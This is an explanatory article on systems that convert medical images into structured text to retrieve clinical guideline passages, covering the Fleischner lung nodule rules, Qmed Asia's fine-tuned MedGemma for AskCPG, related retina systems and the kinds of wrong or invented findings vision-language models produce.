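# Retrieving clinical guidelines from medical images through structured text

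## What the systems do and the ideas they rest on

Clinical decision support software gives clinicians information about a particular patient's care when they have to make decisions about it. Some of these systems start from a medical image. A model turns the image into structured text, a search step uses that text to find matching passages in a collection of clinical guidelines, and a second model uses those passages to write a recommendation, which the clinician can accept or reject.

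A clinical guideline is a document in which a professional society or health authority recommends care for a defined group of patients, usually after an expert panel has reviewed the evidence. Guidelines have conditions, such as an age range, a care setting or a list of excluded patients. A guideline is applicable to a patient when those conditions hold. A recommendation that repeats a guideline word for word can still be wrong if the guideline does not apply to the patient.

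Clinicians often depart from guidelines. A well-studied example is the follow-up of lung nodules, small rounded spots on a chest scan that are mostly harmless but occasionally early cancers. *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines for the Management and Follow-Up* (Aunger, Yip and colleagues, 2025) cites reviews that put guideline-adherent follow-up as low as 29% to 39%. It also describes a cohort of 314 patients at a large American academic hospital. Management departed from an evidence-based strategy in 22% of them. Cancer diagnosis was delayed in 14.5% of those patients and in none of the others.

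The causes include staff comparing a finding with the guideline incorrectly, appointments getting lost, care teams failing to pass on information, and patients being unable to attend. A system that finds the right guideline passage helps staff make the comparison but does little about the other causes. Aunger and colleagues reviewed 31 studies of possible remedies, including decision support tools, and every study reported a benefit. But 20 of the 21 non-randomised studies they graded had a serious or critical risk of bias, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Tracking systems, which follow the patient through to the repeat scan, looked most effective.

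### The models and the lookup

A language model is a program that produces text from text. It learns from a very large body of writing to predict how a text continues, and further training makes it follow instructions and answer questions. A vision-language model takes images as well as text, so a user can give it a chest scan and ask for a list of findings. Both produce fluent text whether or not the content is right.

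Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, bases a language model's answer on known documents. The system first looks up passages in a document collection, then gives them to the model with the question and an instruction to answer from them. Without the lookup, the model would answer from what it learned in training, which may include a superseded guideline, and the clinician would have no passage to check the answer against. Hospital staff can also update a RAG system by replacing a document, without retraining the model.

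### From image to recommendation

Suppose a 52-year-old has a computed tomography (CT) scan of the chest after a car accident. The scan, which builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays, shows one solid lung nodule, 7 mm across. "Solid" means dense throughout, with no hazy part. The nodule is an incidental finding because it is unrelated to the accident. The kind of system described above would handle it roughly as follows.

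| Step | What enters | What leaves | In this case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describe the image | The scan | An image description, usually in fixed fields | Image type: CT. Region: chest. Finding: one solid nodule, 7 mm. Significance: uncertain |
| Write the query | The image description and any patient details | A query, the text that goes to the search | "Follow-up of single solid lung nodule, 7 mm, incidental, age 52" |
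| Search | The query and the knowledge base | A few passages | The table row for single solid nodules |
| Write the recommendation | The passages, the image description and the patient details | A recommendation that cites its passages | Repeat the CT in 6 to 12 months |
| Decide | All of the above, and the scan itself | The clinician's decision | An order for a repeat scan, or a different plan |

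The knowledge base is the curated collection of guidelines. A passage, the unit the system stores and returns, may be a paragraph, a table row, a flowchart step or a whole page. The search may match words or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. AskCPG is one system that goes from image to guideline through text. Designers can also allow abstention, in which the system stops at any step and declines to answer because the image is poor, the search has found nothing suitable or a necessary patient detail is missing.

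### Why the middle step is text

Guidelines consist of words and tables, while a scan contains only pixels. The rule for the 7 mm nodule depends on terms such as "solid", "single" and "6–8 mm", so some component has to translate the image into text. A clinician can read this description and correct it before the search runs. If it gives 7 mm and the clinician measures 9 mm, changing that one number can lead to a different rule. A system could also convert the scan directly into an embedding and search with that, but nobody could then read what it had searched for.

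Text also lets designers reuse existing tools. A hospital with a search tool that answers typed questions about its guidelines can send image descriptions to the same tool. In the newer systems a model writes the findings, but the step from written findings to a guideline is older than vision-language models. Aunger and colleagues include seven studies of programs that read radiologists' reports and classify them against guidelines, and six of reporting templates that prompt the radiologist for the details a guideline needs.

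Later steps cannot recover what the image description omits, however good the search is. If the search and the recommendation draw on the text alone, two scans with the same description lead to the same recommendation, even if the scans are very different. For example, a description might read "one solid nodule, 7 mm". *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a review for primary care doctors in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, advises no surveillance for a solid nodule under 10 mm that lies along a fissure between the lobes of the lung and has smooth margins and an oval, lens-like or triangular shape. Doctors presume such nodules to be benign. The same goes for a nodule with a clearly benign pattern of calcification, or with visible fat. If the description gives only number, density and size, all these patients get a repeat scan they do not need.

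Adding more fields to the structured text reduces the information lost from the image. But the designer has to know in advance which details the guidelines will depend on, and these differ from one guideline to the next. The remaining safeguard is the clinician, who can still open the scan.

### The Fleischner rules

The standard guideline for the running case comes from the Fleischner Society, an international group of specialists in chest imaging and related fields. MacMahon, Naidich and colleagues (2017), in *Guidelines for management of incidental pulmonary nodules detected on CT images*, replaced the society's 2005 rules for solid nodules and its 2013 rules for subsolid ones, which are wholly or partly hazy. North York General Hospital's *Fleischner Society 2017 Guidelines for Management of Incidentally Detected Pulmonary Nodules* (2024) reproduces the recommendations. For solid nodules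 they are:

| Solid nodules | Patient's cancer risk | Under 6 mm | 6–8 mm | Over 8 mm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | Low | Nothing routine | Repeat CT after 6–12 months; consider another at 18–24 months | At 3 months, consider CT, PET/CT or a tissue sample |
| One | High | CT at 12 months is optional | Repeat CT after 6–12 months and again at 18–24 months | At 3 months, consider CT, PET/CT or a tissue sample |
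| Several | Low | Nothing routine | Repeat CT after 3–6 months; consider another at 18–24 months | As for 6–8 mm |
| Several | High | CT at 12 months is optional | Repeat CT after 3–6 months and again at 18–24 months | As for 6–8 mm |

PET/CT adds positron emission tomography to CT, showing how actively tissue takes up a sugar-like tracer. When a patient has several nodules, the most suspicious one guides management, and it may not be the largest.

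For the running case, the guideline therefore recommends a repeat CT after 6 to 12 months. The size bands are based on the risk of cancer. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Management of Incidental Pulmonary Nodules Detected on Computed Tomography Images* (2017) puts the average risk at 0.5% to 2% for single solid nodules of 6 to 8 mm, at considerably less than 1% below 6 mm, and at about 3% for a nodule of 8 mm. The society now gives ranges of months instead of the fixed dates it once gave, so that doctor and patient can consider other illnesses and preferences. Replacing "6–12 months" with a single date in a recommendation removes that flexibility.

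"Size" also has an exact meaning here. It is the average of the long and short axes, rounded to the nearest millimetre, so a nodule measuring 9 mm by 5 mm counts as 7 mm. If the image description gives only the longest diameter, the search will look for rules on a 9 mm nodule, and the patient may face a PET scan or a biopsy at three months. The guideline also gives its bands as volumes, with 100 to 250 cubic millimetres for the middle one, but the two scales do not match exactly. A sphere 8 mm across has a volume of about 268 cubic millimetres, which puts it in the middle band by diameter and the top band by volume.

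The recommended follow-up depends on a nodule's density as well as its size. A single 7 mm nodule of pure ground glass, a haze with no solid part, needs a CT at 6 to 12 months to confirm that it persists, then one every two years until five years. If the nodule is part solid, the first scan comes at 3 to 6 months, and yearly scans follow for five years as long as the nodule is unchanged and its solid part stays under 6 mm. One wrong word in the density field can therefore halve the wait for the first scan or add years of follow-up.

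### Whether the 2017 version is current

The guideline still appears to be the society's latest. Masci, Giuliani and colleagues (2025) describe it that way in *Incidental pulmonary findings on CT in daily practice*, and *Navigating pulmonary nodules*, published in August 2026, bases much of its follow-up advice on it. The version matters because the 2005 rules recommended a scan at 12 months for nodules of 4 to 6 mm. A system with those rules in its knowledge base would recommend a scan for a low-risk patient with a 5 mm nodule, which the society no longer advises as routine.

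McIntosh (2026), in *A new framework for pulmonary nodules*, reports that the society's updated glossary changes the terms for nodule size and introduces the broad categories "simple" and "complex". The rules have not changed, and neither category appears in the 2017 table, so an image description in the new terms would match the rules less well.

New evidence may affect a later revision. *Less intensive follow-up of small pulmonary nodules does not significantly increase risk* (Ryu, 2026) summarises a trial that randomised groups of patients with small nodules. The trial failed to show that less intensive follow-up was noninferior, meaning it could not rule out that such follow-up is worse by more than a margin fixed beforehand. The title's finding of no significant increase in risk is compatible with this result, but it does not establish that less intensive follow-up is safe.

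### Facts outside the image

The table requires a risk category, and the scan supplies only part of the information needed to assign it. STS's *Fleischner Society Recommendations for Follow-Up of Lung Nodules*, a page from the Society of Thoracic Surgeons, separates low from high risk at a 5% chance per year of developing lung cancer, as perceived by the clinician. CT can show spiky margins, an upper-lobe position and emphysema, but not smoking history or family history. Smoking matters most. Masci and colleagues report that it increases risk 10- to 35-fold, compared with 1.5-fold for a family history of lung cancer. For the 7 mm nodule, the category determines only whether the second scan is recommended or optional. For a 5 mm nodule, it determines whether a follow-up scan is an option at all.

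Earlier scans can also change the recommendation. According to *Navigating pulmonary nodules*, a solid nodule that has stayed stable for 18 to 24 months is likely benign, and surveillance may stop. If the accident patient had a CT two years ago that showed the same nodule at 7 mm, the recommended rescan in 6 to 12 months may be unnecessary, even though the system described the new scan correctly and found the right row.

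The guideline covers only adults of 35 and over, because lung cancer in younger people is rare enough that doctors judge each case separately. It excludes people in lung cancer screening programmes. It also excludes people with a known cancer, because a nodule may be a metastasis, and people with weakened immune systems, because a nodule may be an infection. Massachusetts General Hospital excludes patients with a suspected infection as well, and it has a separate flowchart for infection and known cancer.

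Summaries of the guideline state these limits differently. The sheet from North York General Hospital lists screening, immunosuppression and known primary cancer but gives no age limit. The tables from Massachusetts General Hospital mention only screening, and the other exclusions appear in the text some pages earlier. A system that stored either set of tables without the surrounding text could apply the rules to a 25-year-old. The cancer exclusion also varies. Masci and colleagues exclude patients with a "recent history of malignancy", while *Navigating pulmonary nodules* excludes patients with any history of it. The rules would cover a woman whose breast cancer was cured twelve years ago under the first wording but not the second.

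Other guidelines give different advice for patients the Fleischner rules don't cover, and sometimes for patients they do. The review *Pulmonary nodules* compares several. For a solid 7 mm nodule found in high-risk screening, the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres, advises a low-dose CT in 6 months. The American College of Chest Physicians advises a first CT at 3 to 6 months if the patient has risk factors, whereas the Fleischner rules advise one at 6 to 12 months. All three passages match the query "solid nodule, 7 mm", so choosing between them requires knowing the reason for the scan, the patient's history and which guideline the hospital uses.

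*Lung nodule detection and potential impact on guideline-based management* evaluated three commercial detection programs and found that the Fleischner rules applied to only 26% to 28% of the actionable nodules each program detected, largely because many patients already had cancer or were outside the age limit. In a hospital with a similar mix of patients, a system that went straight from "solid, 7 mm" to the Fleischner table would usually be using the wrong guideline.

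## Turning a medical image into structured text

Developers produce image descriptions in three ways. A classifier picks labels from a fixed list, a vision-language model fills in named fields, or a report generator writes free text like a radiologist's report. Some systems combine these methods.

### Labels, fields and full reports

A classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed set of categories and gives each category a probability. *End-to-end development of a retrieval-augmented large language model* (Teslyuk, Narushynska and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for documents using the most probable category. In its example, a patient sends a photograph of a rash and the classifier gives psoriasis a probability of 65%. The search finds two documents on psoriasis and one on eczema medicines, and the language model recommends steroid creams and phototherapy for psoriasis.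 The search doesn't use the other 35%, even though eczema and psoriasis can look alike. The paper tests the system only on simulated cases, so the example mainly illustrates the design.

A single label from a classifier can be enough when the guideline uses the same categories. For example, doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale, and much of the follow-up depends on the grade. But a correct label of "nodule" on a lung scan is not enough to apply the Fleischner rules, which also require the nodules' size, number and density.

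Classifiers can also output descriptors. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (Harmanani, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for breast images that predicts features such as an irregular shape or spiky margins, each with a probability. A language model then writes an explanation based on these features, their probabilities, the predicted chance of cancer and a section of BI-RADS, the standard American system for describing breast images. The developers supplied the guideline text themselves, so the results don't show whether a system could find it by searching.

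Their experiments measure how much worse a model performs when it uses a list of descriptors instead of the whole image. On breast ultrasound, a model using the whole image scored 93.5% on AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random cancer above a random benign lesion. A version using only the descriptors scored 91.8%. On mammograms, the score fell from 82.4% to 81.8%, well within the variation between runs. But on photographs of 200 bird species, which the team used as a check outside medicine, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 67.0%, even with 112 descriptors. A guideline search has to distinguish many passages, not just benign from malignant, so the bird result may better indicate how much its performance would drop.

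With a vision-language model, the developer lists the fields in the prompt and can add one without training a new classifier. The prompt in *From Pixels to Explanations* (2026) lists six items to check in a retinal photograph, including bleeding and abnormal new blood vessels, and the model has to mark each as present, absent or not clearly visible. Without the third option, the entries for a blurred photograph could all be "absent", the same as for a healthy eye. Filling in fields well is still hard. *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-WV 2025* (Karim and Uzuner, 2025) describes a system entered in a contest to answer questions about wound photographs and fill in wound attributes. It came third of 19 teams, with an average score of 41%.

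A report generator can describe findings that a fixed form has no field for. *HeteroRAG* (2025) prompts its model for a radiology report in two parts, "Findings" for what the image shows and "Impression" for what it means. Such text is harder to search with, because chest reports often list what is absent, as in "no pleural effusion", and a search that matches words may return passages on effusion. Some generators also look up other patients' reports as examples, and can copy those patients' findings into the new report. The *HeteroRAG* prompt tells the model to use these reports for comparison and not as the basis for a diagnosis.

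Labels can also guide report generation. In *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), the model first predicts which diseases are present, then passes its predictions to the component that writes the text.

### A sample record

Lee, Abdul Halim and Goh (2025), of the Kuala Lumpur health technology company Qmed Asia, use a format with a label and four descriptive fields in *Fine-Tuning MedGemma for Clinical Captioning to Enhance Multimodal RAG over Malaysia CPGs* (clinical practice guidelines). The model writes the record as JSON, a text format in which software can read each field separately. A record for a retinal photograph might contain the following:

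| Field | Example | Use in the later search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | Moderate diabetic retinopathy | Points to the guideline, and often to the row for that grade |
| Image type | Colour photograph of the retina | Can exclude passages about other examinations |
| Anatomical region | Retina | Separates uses of the same word, such as bleeding in the retina and in the brain |
| Key findings | Small haemorrhages; fatty deposits close to the macula | Supplies details that can change the advice. Deposits near the macula, the centre of sharp vision, may mean swelling there |
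| Clinical significance | Moderate retinopathy with possible macular swelling | Adds the diagnostic terms that guidelines use in their headings |

The prediction and the clinical significance largely reflect the same judgement, so they will tend to agree even when both are wrong. A clinician can partly check them against the key findings. For example, if the record lists abnormal new vessels beside "moderate", the clinician can see the contradiction, because new vessels belong to the most severe grade.

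The format has no fields for image quality, size or which eye the photograph shows. Lee and colleagues say they want the captions to be "uncertainty-aware", but no field records the model's confidence, and they did not measure it. For the 7 mm lung nodule, "solid" and "7 mm" would have to appear among the key findings, and the format would not flag their absence. A separate size field would show when the size was missing, and measuring software could fill it in.

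### How Qmed Asia trained its model

Public image collections often give a diagnosis for each image but no description. Lee and colleagues supplied the missing descriptions through knowledge distillation, in which a large "teacher" model produces training examples for a smaller "student". The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5, and the student was MedGemma-4B, an open medical vision-language model from Google with about 4 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. A company can run an open model on its own computers, so it need not send patients' images to an outside provider.

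The images came from three public collections: retinal photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy, chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, and magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions. GPT-5 filled in the fields for each image and was instructed not to give advice on management. The researchers kept a record only if its label exactly matched the known diagnosis, and they continued until they had enough records for each category. They dropped five of the 15 X-ray categories because those yielded too few correct records. The final set had 1,676 pairs of image and text: 500 retinal images across five grades, 676 skin images across seven kinds of lesion, and 500 chest X-rays across the remaining ten categories.

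This filter checks only the label, so a record with the right grade and an invented haemorrhage would pass, and the student would learn from it. The risk is realistic because *Fundus-R1* (2026) found that models prompted directly about retinal photographs tend to over-interpret them and reason inconsistently. *Fundus-R1* first gathered the typical signs of each disease from ophthalmic references to guide the text.

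Qmed Asia trained the student on GPT-5's finished text, which also gave it less information about the teacher's uncertainty than distillation can provide. If GPT-5 had assigned similar probabilities to "moderate" and "severe", the training example contained only the word it produced. In the fuller method, the student is trained on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to possible next words. Google's developers did this for a later MedGemma, sampling 256 of the teacher's scores at each step, according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026).

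To adapt MedGemma, the researchers used QLoRA, short for quantised low-rank adaptation. It makes fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a particular task, much cheaper. A model's weights sit in large matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. Low-rank adaptation leaves each matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

Here B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one, so together they hold far fewer numbers than W. If W has 2,500 rows and 2,500 columns, it holds 6.25 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the correction holds only 80,000 numbers, about 1.3% as many. The correction can change W only in a limited number of independent directions, but that is often enough to teach the model a format or a narrow task.

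"Quantised" means that the software rounds the unchanged weights, typically from 16 bits each to 4, so that they take up less memory. For 4 billion weights, that reduces storage from about 8 gigabytes to 2. The small matrices B and A stay at higher precision because training has to change them in fine steps.

The researchers trained the model on 1,173 of the pairs, going through them ten times. They used another 335 to check for overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones, and kept 168 for the final test.

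### Results on 168 images

Lee and colleagues compared the model before and after fine-tuning. They scored the label against the known diagnosis and scored the description with RAGAS, a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems. Each table cell gives the score before and after fine-tuning.

| | Retina (50 images) | Skin (68 images) | Chest X-ray (50 images) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label accuracy | 0.52 → 0.62 | 0.09 → 0.43 | 0.42 → 0.52 |
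| Faithfulness | 0.30 → 0.57 | 0.32 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.53 |
| Answer relevancy | 0.44 → 0.45 | 0.38 → 0.48 | 0.49 → 0.56 |
| Answer correctness | 0.41 → 0.62 | 0.28 → 0.56 | 0.46 → 0.58 |

Accuracy clearly improved only for skin images, where correct labels rose from 6 to 29 of 68. They rose from 26 to 31 of 50 for retinal images and from 21 to 26 of 50 for chest X-rays, but neither gain alone is strong evidence of improvement. If two equally good models disagreed on only five images, one of them would be right on all five about 6% of the time. If they disagreed on more, a lead of five would be even less surprising.

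Even the skin gain may come partly from the model learning the expected label names during fine-tuning, rather than from better reading of images. The untuned model scored 9%, below the roughly 14% expected from guessing among seven equally common lesions, so it may not have been using those names. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives the first MedGemma 4B a score of 72% on a multiple-choice skin test. The images were different, but that model had some knowledge of skin disease.

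The other classification figures are unreliable. Precision is the share of a model's positive calls that are right, recall is the share of true cases it finds, and F1 combines the two. In five of the six rows of the published table, F1 equals precision to four decimal places. The recall figures are also odd. Average recall equals accuracy when every category has the same number of images, and the researchers describe their data as balanced. Yet the table gives the untuned model a recall of 0.68 and an accuracy of 0.52 on retinal images. Taken at face value, recall for chest X-rays fell from 0.67 to 0.58 after fine-tuning. Accuracy is the safer measure because its values match whole numbers of images.

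All these scores probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the filtered test set contained only images that GPT-5 had labelled correctly. GPT-5 itself would therefore score 100%. The test excluded the images GPT-5 misread, which are likely to be harder on average. It also excluded the five missing categories of chest X-ray, although clinics will still see patients with those conditions. The before-and-after comparison is fair because both versions were tested on the same images, but a hospital should not expect 62% accuracy on its own retinal photographs.

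The RAGAS scores have a different problem, which is that nobody checked the model's statements against the image itself. Faithfulness is the share of statements in a text that its source supports, and the source here was GPT-5's description of the same image. A score of 0.57 means that GPT-5's text supported a little over half of what the tuned model wrote about a typical retinal photograph. Some of the unsupported statements may be true, if GPT-5 left them out, and some of the supported ones may be false, if both models made the same mistake. Answer correctness used the same GPT-5 text as its reference. The rise in these scores shows that the tuned model learned to write more like GPT-5. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' interpretation that the model invents fewer findings.

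Lee and colleagues call the tuned model a "high-quality query generator", but they ran no queries and left the full system to future work. Label accuracy is a poor substitute for testing retrieval, because some labeling errors affect the search more than others. A model that mistakes moderate retinopathy for severe may still lead to the right guideline, though perhaps to the wrong row, while one that mistakes a melanoma for a harmless mole may miss the melanoma guideline entirely.

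### AskCPG in use

Qmed Asia built the model for AskCPG, a guideline service it developed with the health technology assessment section of Malaysia's Ministry of Health. AskCPG began as a RAG system for typed questions. According to Qmed Asia's *Clinical AI · AskCPG*, answers link to the source section of a guideline, and the service is free for public healthcare workers. In *Sharing our product integration with MedGemma*, Manfye, one of the developers, explains that when a user uploads a picture, MedGemma writes its findings, and the system combines them with the user's question to search the country's 121 guidelines. The clinician can use the typed question to add the patient's age and history, which the image lacks.

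Google's *Elevating national guideline inquiries with MedGemma's multimodal reasoning* reports that the image version launched in July 2025 and now serves over a thousand healthcare professionals a month. It also reports that engagement rose by 30%, especially for questions about eyes, skin and breathing, and that Qmed Asia cut its costs by over 60% by running its own model. Google mentions internal evaluations that found better reliability and closer agreement with guidelines, but gives no figures. The usage numbers suggest that clinicians want to search with images, but they don't measure how often the answers are right, because they include users who received the wrong passage.

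OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a month after AskCPG began accepting images, so Qmed Asia must have introduced the model that learned from GPT-5 after the launch. The study's results therefore cannot apply to the launch version, and some of the reported use may involve an earlier model.

In a test of the whole service, AskCPG would search from images and experts would judge the resulting guideline advice. The evidence library in Qmed Asia's *Resources* covers certifications, partnerships, technical research and mentions by Google and Intel, but includes no such test. The company's product page names suitable outcomes to measure, including less time spent searching and closer adherence to protocols, but reports no results for them.

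### Passing a separate grade to the language model

MedGemma has to produce both the label and the description, whereas *Retina-RAG* (Zaian, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) splits these tasks between two models. A dedicated classifier grades diabetic retinopathy and detects macular swelling. A vision-language model with 7 billion weights then receives the classifier's outputs, along with passages from a curated collection of eye-disease knowledge, and writes the report. The team adapted the vision-language model with low-rank corrections of the kind described above, and the system runs on one consumer graphics card.

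Retina-RAG scored an F1 of 0.731 for the retinopathy grade and 0.948 for macular swelling. The same language model without special training scored 0.096 and 0.732, and MMed-RAG, an earlier medical RAG system, scored 0.541 and 0.641. These gaps are large, but they don't isolate the benefit of a separate classifier. An untrained general model is a weak baseline for a system trained to grade retinas. A closer comparison would train a single vision-language model on the same images to do the work of both the classifier and the language model. The F1 of 0.731 also can't be compared with Qmed Asia's accuracy of 0.62, because the images and the measures differ.

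Keeping the classifier separate from the language model still lets a hospital test the classifier by itself, replace it without changing the language model, and set a probability below which the system abstains. The measures for the written reports are less informative. Zaian and colleagues report 0.438 on ROUGE-L, which counts words shared in the same order with a reference text, and 0.884 on a measure of similarity in meaning. A report that has "no haemorrhage" where the reference has "haemorrhage" could still score well on ROUGE-L.

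A language model that receives a grade may also fit its description of the image to that grade. *From Pixels to Explanations* gives the model the predicted grade, asks about each type of lesion, and then requests a sentence on why the grade is consistent with the visible findings. The prompt calls for this justification even when the classifier is wrong. A safer design would have the model list the lesions before it receives the grade, so that a mismatch between the list and the grade could alert the clinician.

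### Newer versions of MedGemma

Qmed Asia's starting model is now two generations old. Golden and Mahvar (2026) announced an update in January in *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*. The scores below are percentages from the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* and include Google's much larger general model, Gemini 3 Pro, for comparison.

| Test | MedGemma 1 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemini 3 Pro |
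| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retinal photographs, accuracy | 64.9 | 76.8 | 63.4 |
| Skin, multiple choice, accuracy | 71.8 | 73.5 | 84.0 |
| Chest X-ray, five conditions, average F1 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 51.2 |
| Chest X-ray reports, RadGraph F1 | 21.9 | 27.2 | 20.8 |
| CT volumes, accuracy | 58.2 | 61.1 | 61.0 |

The update helped most with retinal photographs, where the small model also beats the large one. It hardly changed chest X-ray classification, and on one set of questions about medical images the score fell from 72.3 to 59.8. A hospital that replaces the model therefore has to retest each type of image it uses. RadGraph F1, which measures how closely the clinical findings in a generated report match those in the radiologist's, remains low for all three models. Google's developers say that the model needs clinical fine-tuning before deployment and that changing the prompt sometimes changed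 scores considerably.

MedGemma 1.5 can also draw a box to mark where a finding is. On chest X-rays, the average overlap between its boxes and the reference boxes rose from 3% to 38%. Such boxes would often be only roughly in the right place, but they could still show a clinician where to look when checking the description.

Unlike Qmed Asia's study, the update covers CT, the type of scan in the lung nodule case. But the model may not receive every slice of a scan. In training and testing, Google's developers gave it at most 85 slices, evenly spaced if the scan had more. A chest scan covers a height of roughly 300 mm, so the slices would be about 3.5 mm apart. A 7 mm nodule would appear on about two of them, and a 3 mm nodule might fall between them. If a study contains two versions of the same scan, they share the 85 slices and the gaps double. Slices this far apart are a poor basis for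 measuring a nodule near the 8 mm boundary.

*Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced the next generation of MedGemma on 3 December. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes a version with 25.2 billion weights for hospital servers and a smaller one for phones and laptops. Both can work with patient records and call on other software, which might supply the history that an image lacks. *MedGemma 2* (Redacción Médica, 2026) reports that the model also cites the guidelines it relies on, and that the small version scores 82.3% on MedQA, up from 69.1% for its predecessor. MedQA consists of written exam questions, so the gain doesn't show whether MedGemma 2 describes images any better.

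## Wrong and invented findings in the image description

Any model that writes the image description will get some findings wrong, and the search will treat those findings the same as correct ones. The table orders the errors roughly by how much they mislead the search.

| Error | Example | Likely effect on the search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed finding | A chest X-ray shows a nodule, but the description reads "clear lungs" | The query never mentions a nodule, so the nodule guideline does not come up |
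| False finding | The description of a healthy retina lists small haemorrhages | The search returns retinopathy advice that the patient doesn't need |
| Wrong site | The description places a liver mass in the lung | The search returns the wrong guideline |
| Lost uncertainty | "Possible melanoma" becomes "melanoma" | The search favours passages on treatment over passages on confirming the diagnosis |
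| Wrong severity | The description calls severe retinopathy moderate | The search finds the right guideline but the wrong row |
| Wrong or missing size | The description gives a 7 mm nodule as 5 mm, or only as "small" | The search finds the wrong row, or several rows that match equally well |
| Wrong side | The description places a right kidney mass in the left kidney | The search often finds the right passage anyway, but the wrong side may carry over into the recommendation |

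A description can miss one finding and invent another. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) describes a urinary tract X-ray with a ureterocele, a ballooning of the lower end of the ureter into the bladder. GPT-5 missed it and confidently reported multiple cysts. A search based on that description would return advice on cysts.

Radiologists make some of the same errors as models. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), three chest radiologists rated reports on emergency department X-rays without knowing their source. In one case, the original radiologist and two of the five models failed to report fluid around both lungs. Experts also disagree about how much an error matters. *TransXplainRRG* (2026) lists missed nodules, unsupported findings and findings placed on the wrong side in generated reports, and the two radiologists who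 sorted the reports by risk agreed only moderately.

### Side and size

In *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked models to draw a box around a named structure, usually an organ. They analysed 56 boxes per model where the request named a side, such as "left kidney". GPT-5.5 never put the box in the wrong half of the image, but Gemini-3-Flash did so 32% of the time and GPT-5.1 75%. Guessing would be wrong about 50% of the time, so GPT-5.1 was probably making a systematic mistake. Radiologists usually view these images as if facing the patient, with the patient's left on the right of the picture, and a model that ignores this convention gets the sides backwards. The test didn't check written descriptions, so a model that fails it may still write the correct side.

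Small targets were especially hard for the models to locate. The researchers scored each box by its overlap with the correct one, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. GPT-5.5 scored 0.44 on the largest quarter of the targets and 0.06 on the smallest. In one CT scan, four of five models completely missed a small lung cancer.

To measure a lesion, a model must find its edges and know how many millimetres each pixel covers. Scan files usually store the pixel size, but screenshots often lose it. In *MedVision*, Yao, Zong and colleagues (2025) supplied the pixel size and found that existing open models still measured tumours poorly. A model they trained for the task had an average error of 26%. On a 7 mm nodule, that would be about 1.8 mm, enough to move it into the band below 6 mm or the one above 8 mm. Letting the model call a calculator removed its arithmetic errors but left the size error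 at 26%, so the main problem was locating the lesion. Most of the tumours were in the brain or kidneys, so the error on lung nodules may differ. Still, dedicated measuring software or a clinician's own measurement is a safer source for the size field.

### Vision in the newest models

The newest models are much better at simple visual tasks, but they are not consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on every repeat and on close variants of the question, they averaged 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

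The questions were not medical, and the researchers chose ones that some earlier model had failed, so the results probably overstate how often the best models misread an ordinary picture. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people. The inconsistency is itself a problem for a clinic, because the same scan, uploaded twice, could produce two different descriptions and lead to different guideline passages.

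### Descriptions of missing images

A model can also describe an image it never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent 200 questions about images to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without attaching any images. On average, the models described visual details over 60% of the time without expressing any doubt. For most models, the rate rose to 90–100% when the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. These models date from 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

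The researchers call a description of a nonexistent image a mirage, and use "hallucination" for false details added to a real image. When they asked Gemini-2.5-Pro to examine a retinal photograph that did not exist, it listed tiny bulges in the blood vessels, haemorrhages and fatty deposits near the macula, findings that could also appear in a genuine record for diabetic retinopathy.

When models invent findings, they tend to invent disease. The researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose each of five kinds of missing image, including a chest X-ray and a skin mole. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but overall the model named diseases much more often, including heart attack, melanoma and other cancers. The prompt falsely stated that it had one attachment, which encourages models to describe images that are not there. Invented descriptions can also be falsely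 reassuring. In another test, GPT-5 described a nonexistent chest X-ray as normal.

In a guideline system, a failed upload could therefore produce a query that states a definite finding. The software typically sends the image with a fixed prompt, which still reaches the model if the upload fails or the software drops the image between two steps. Because the prompt implies that an image is there, the model may write a complete record with "moderate diabetic retinopathy" in the prediction field. The search then finds the passage for that grade. Every later step works correctly, but if those steps receive only text, they cannot detect that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues found that chat websites detected missing images more often than the programming interfaces that developers use to build such systems, but mentioning an attachment in the prompt largely removed that advantage.

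Good test scores don't rule out wrong or invented findings. Across six common tests, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the researchers removed the images. Lucky guesses explain only part of this. Many questions were multiple choice, and one test had only yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores about 50%. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions and answers from a chest X-ray test. Without seeing any images, it beat the leading models on new questions from the same test and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

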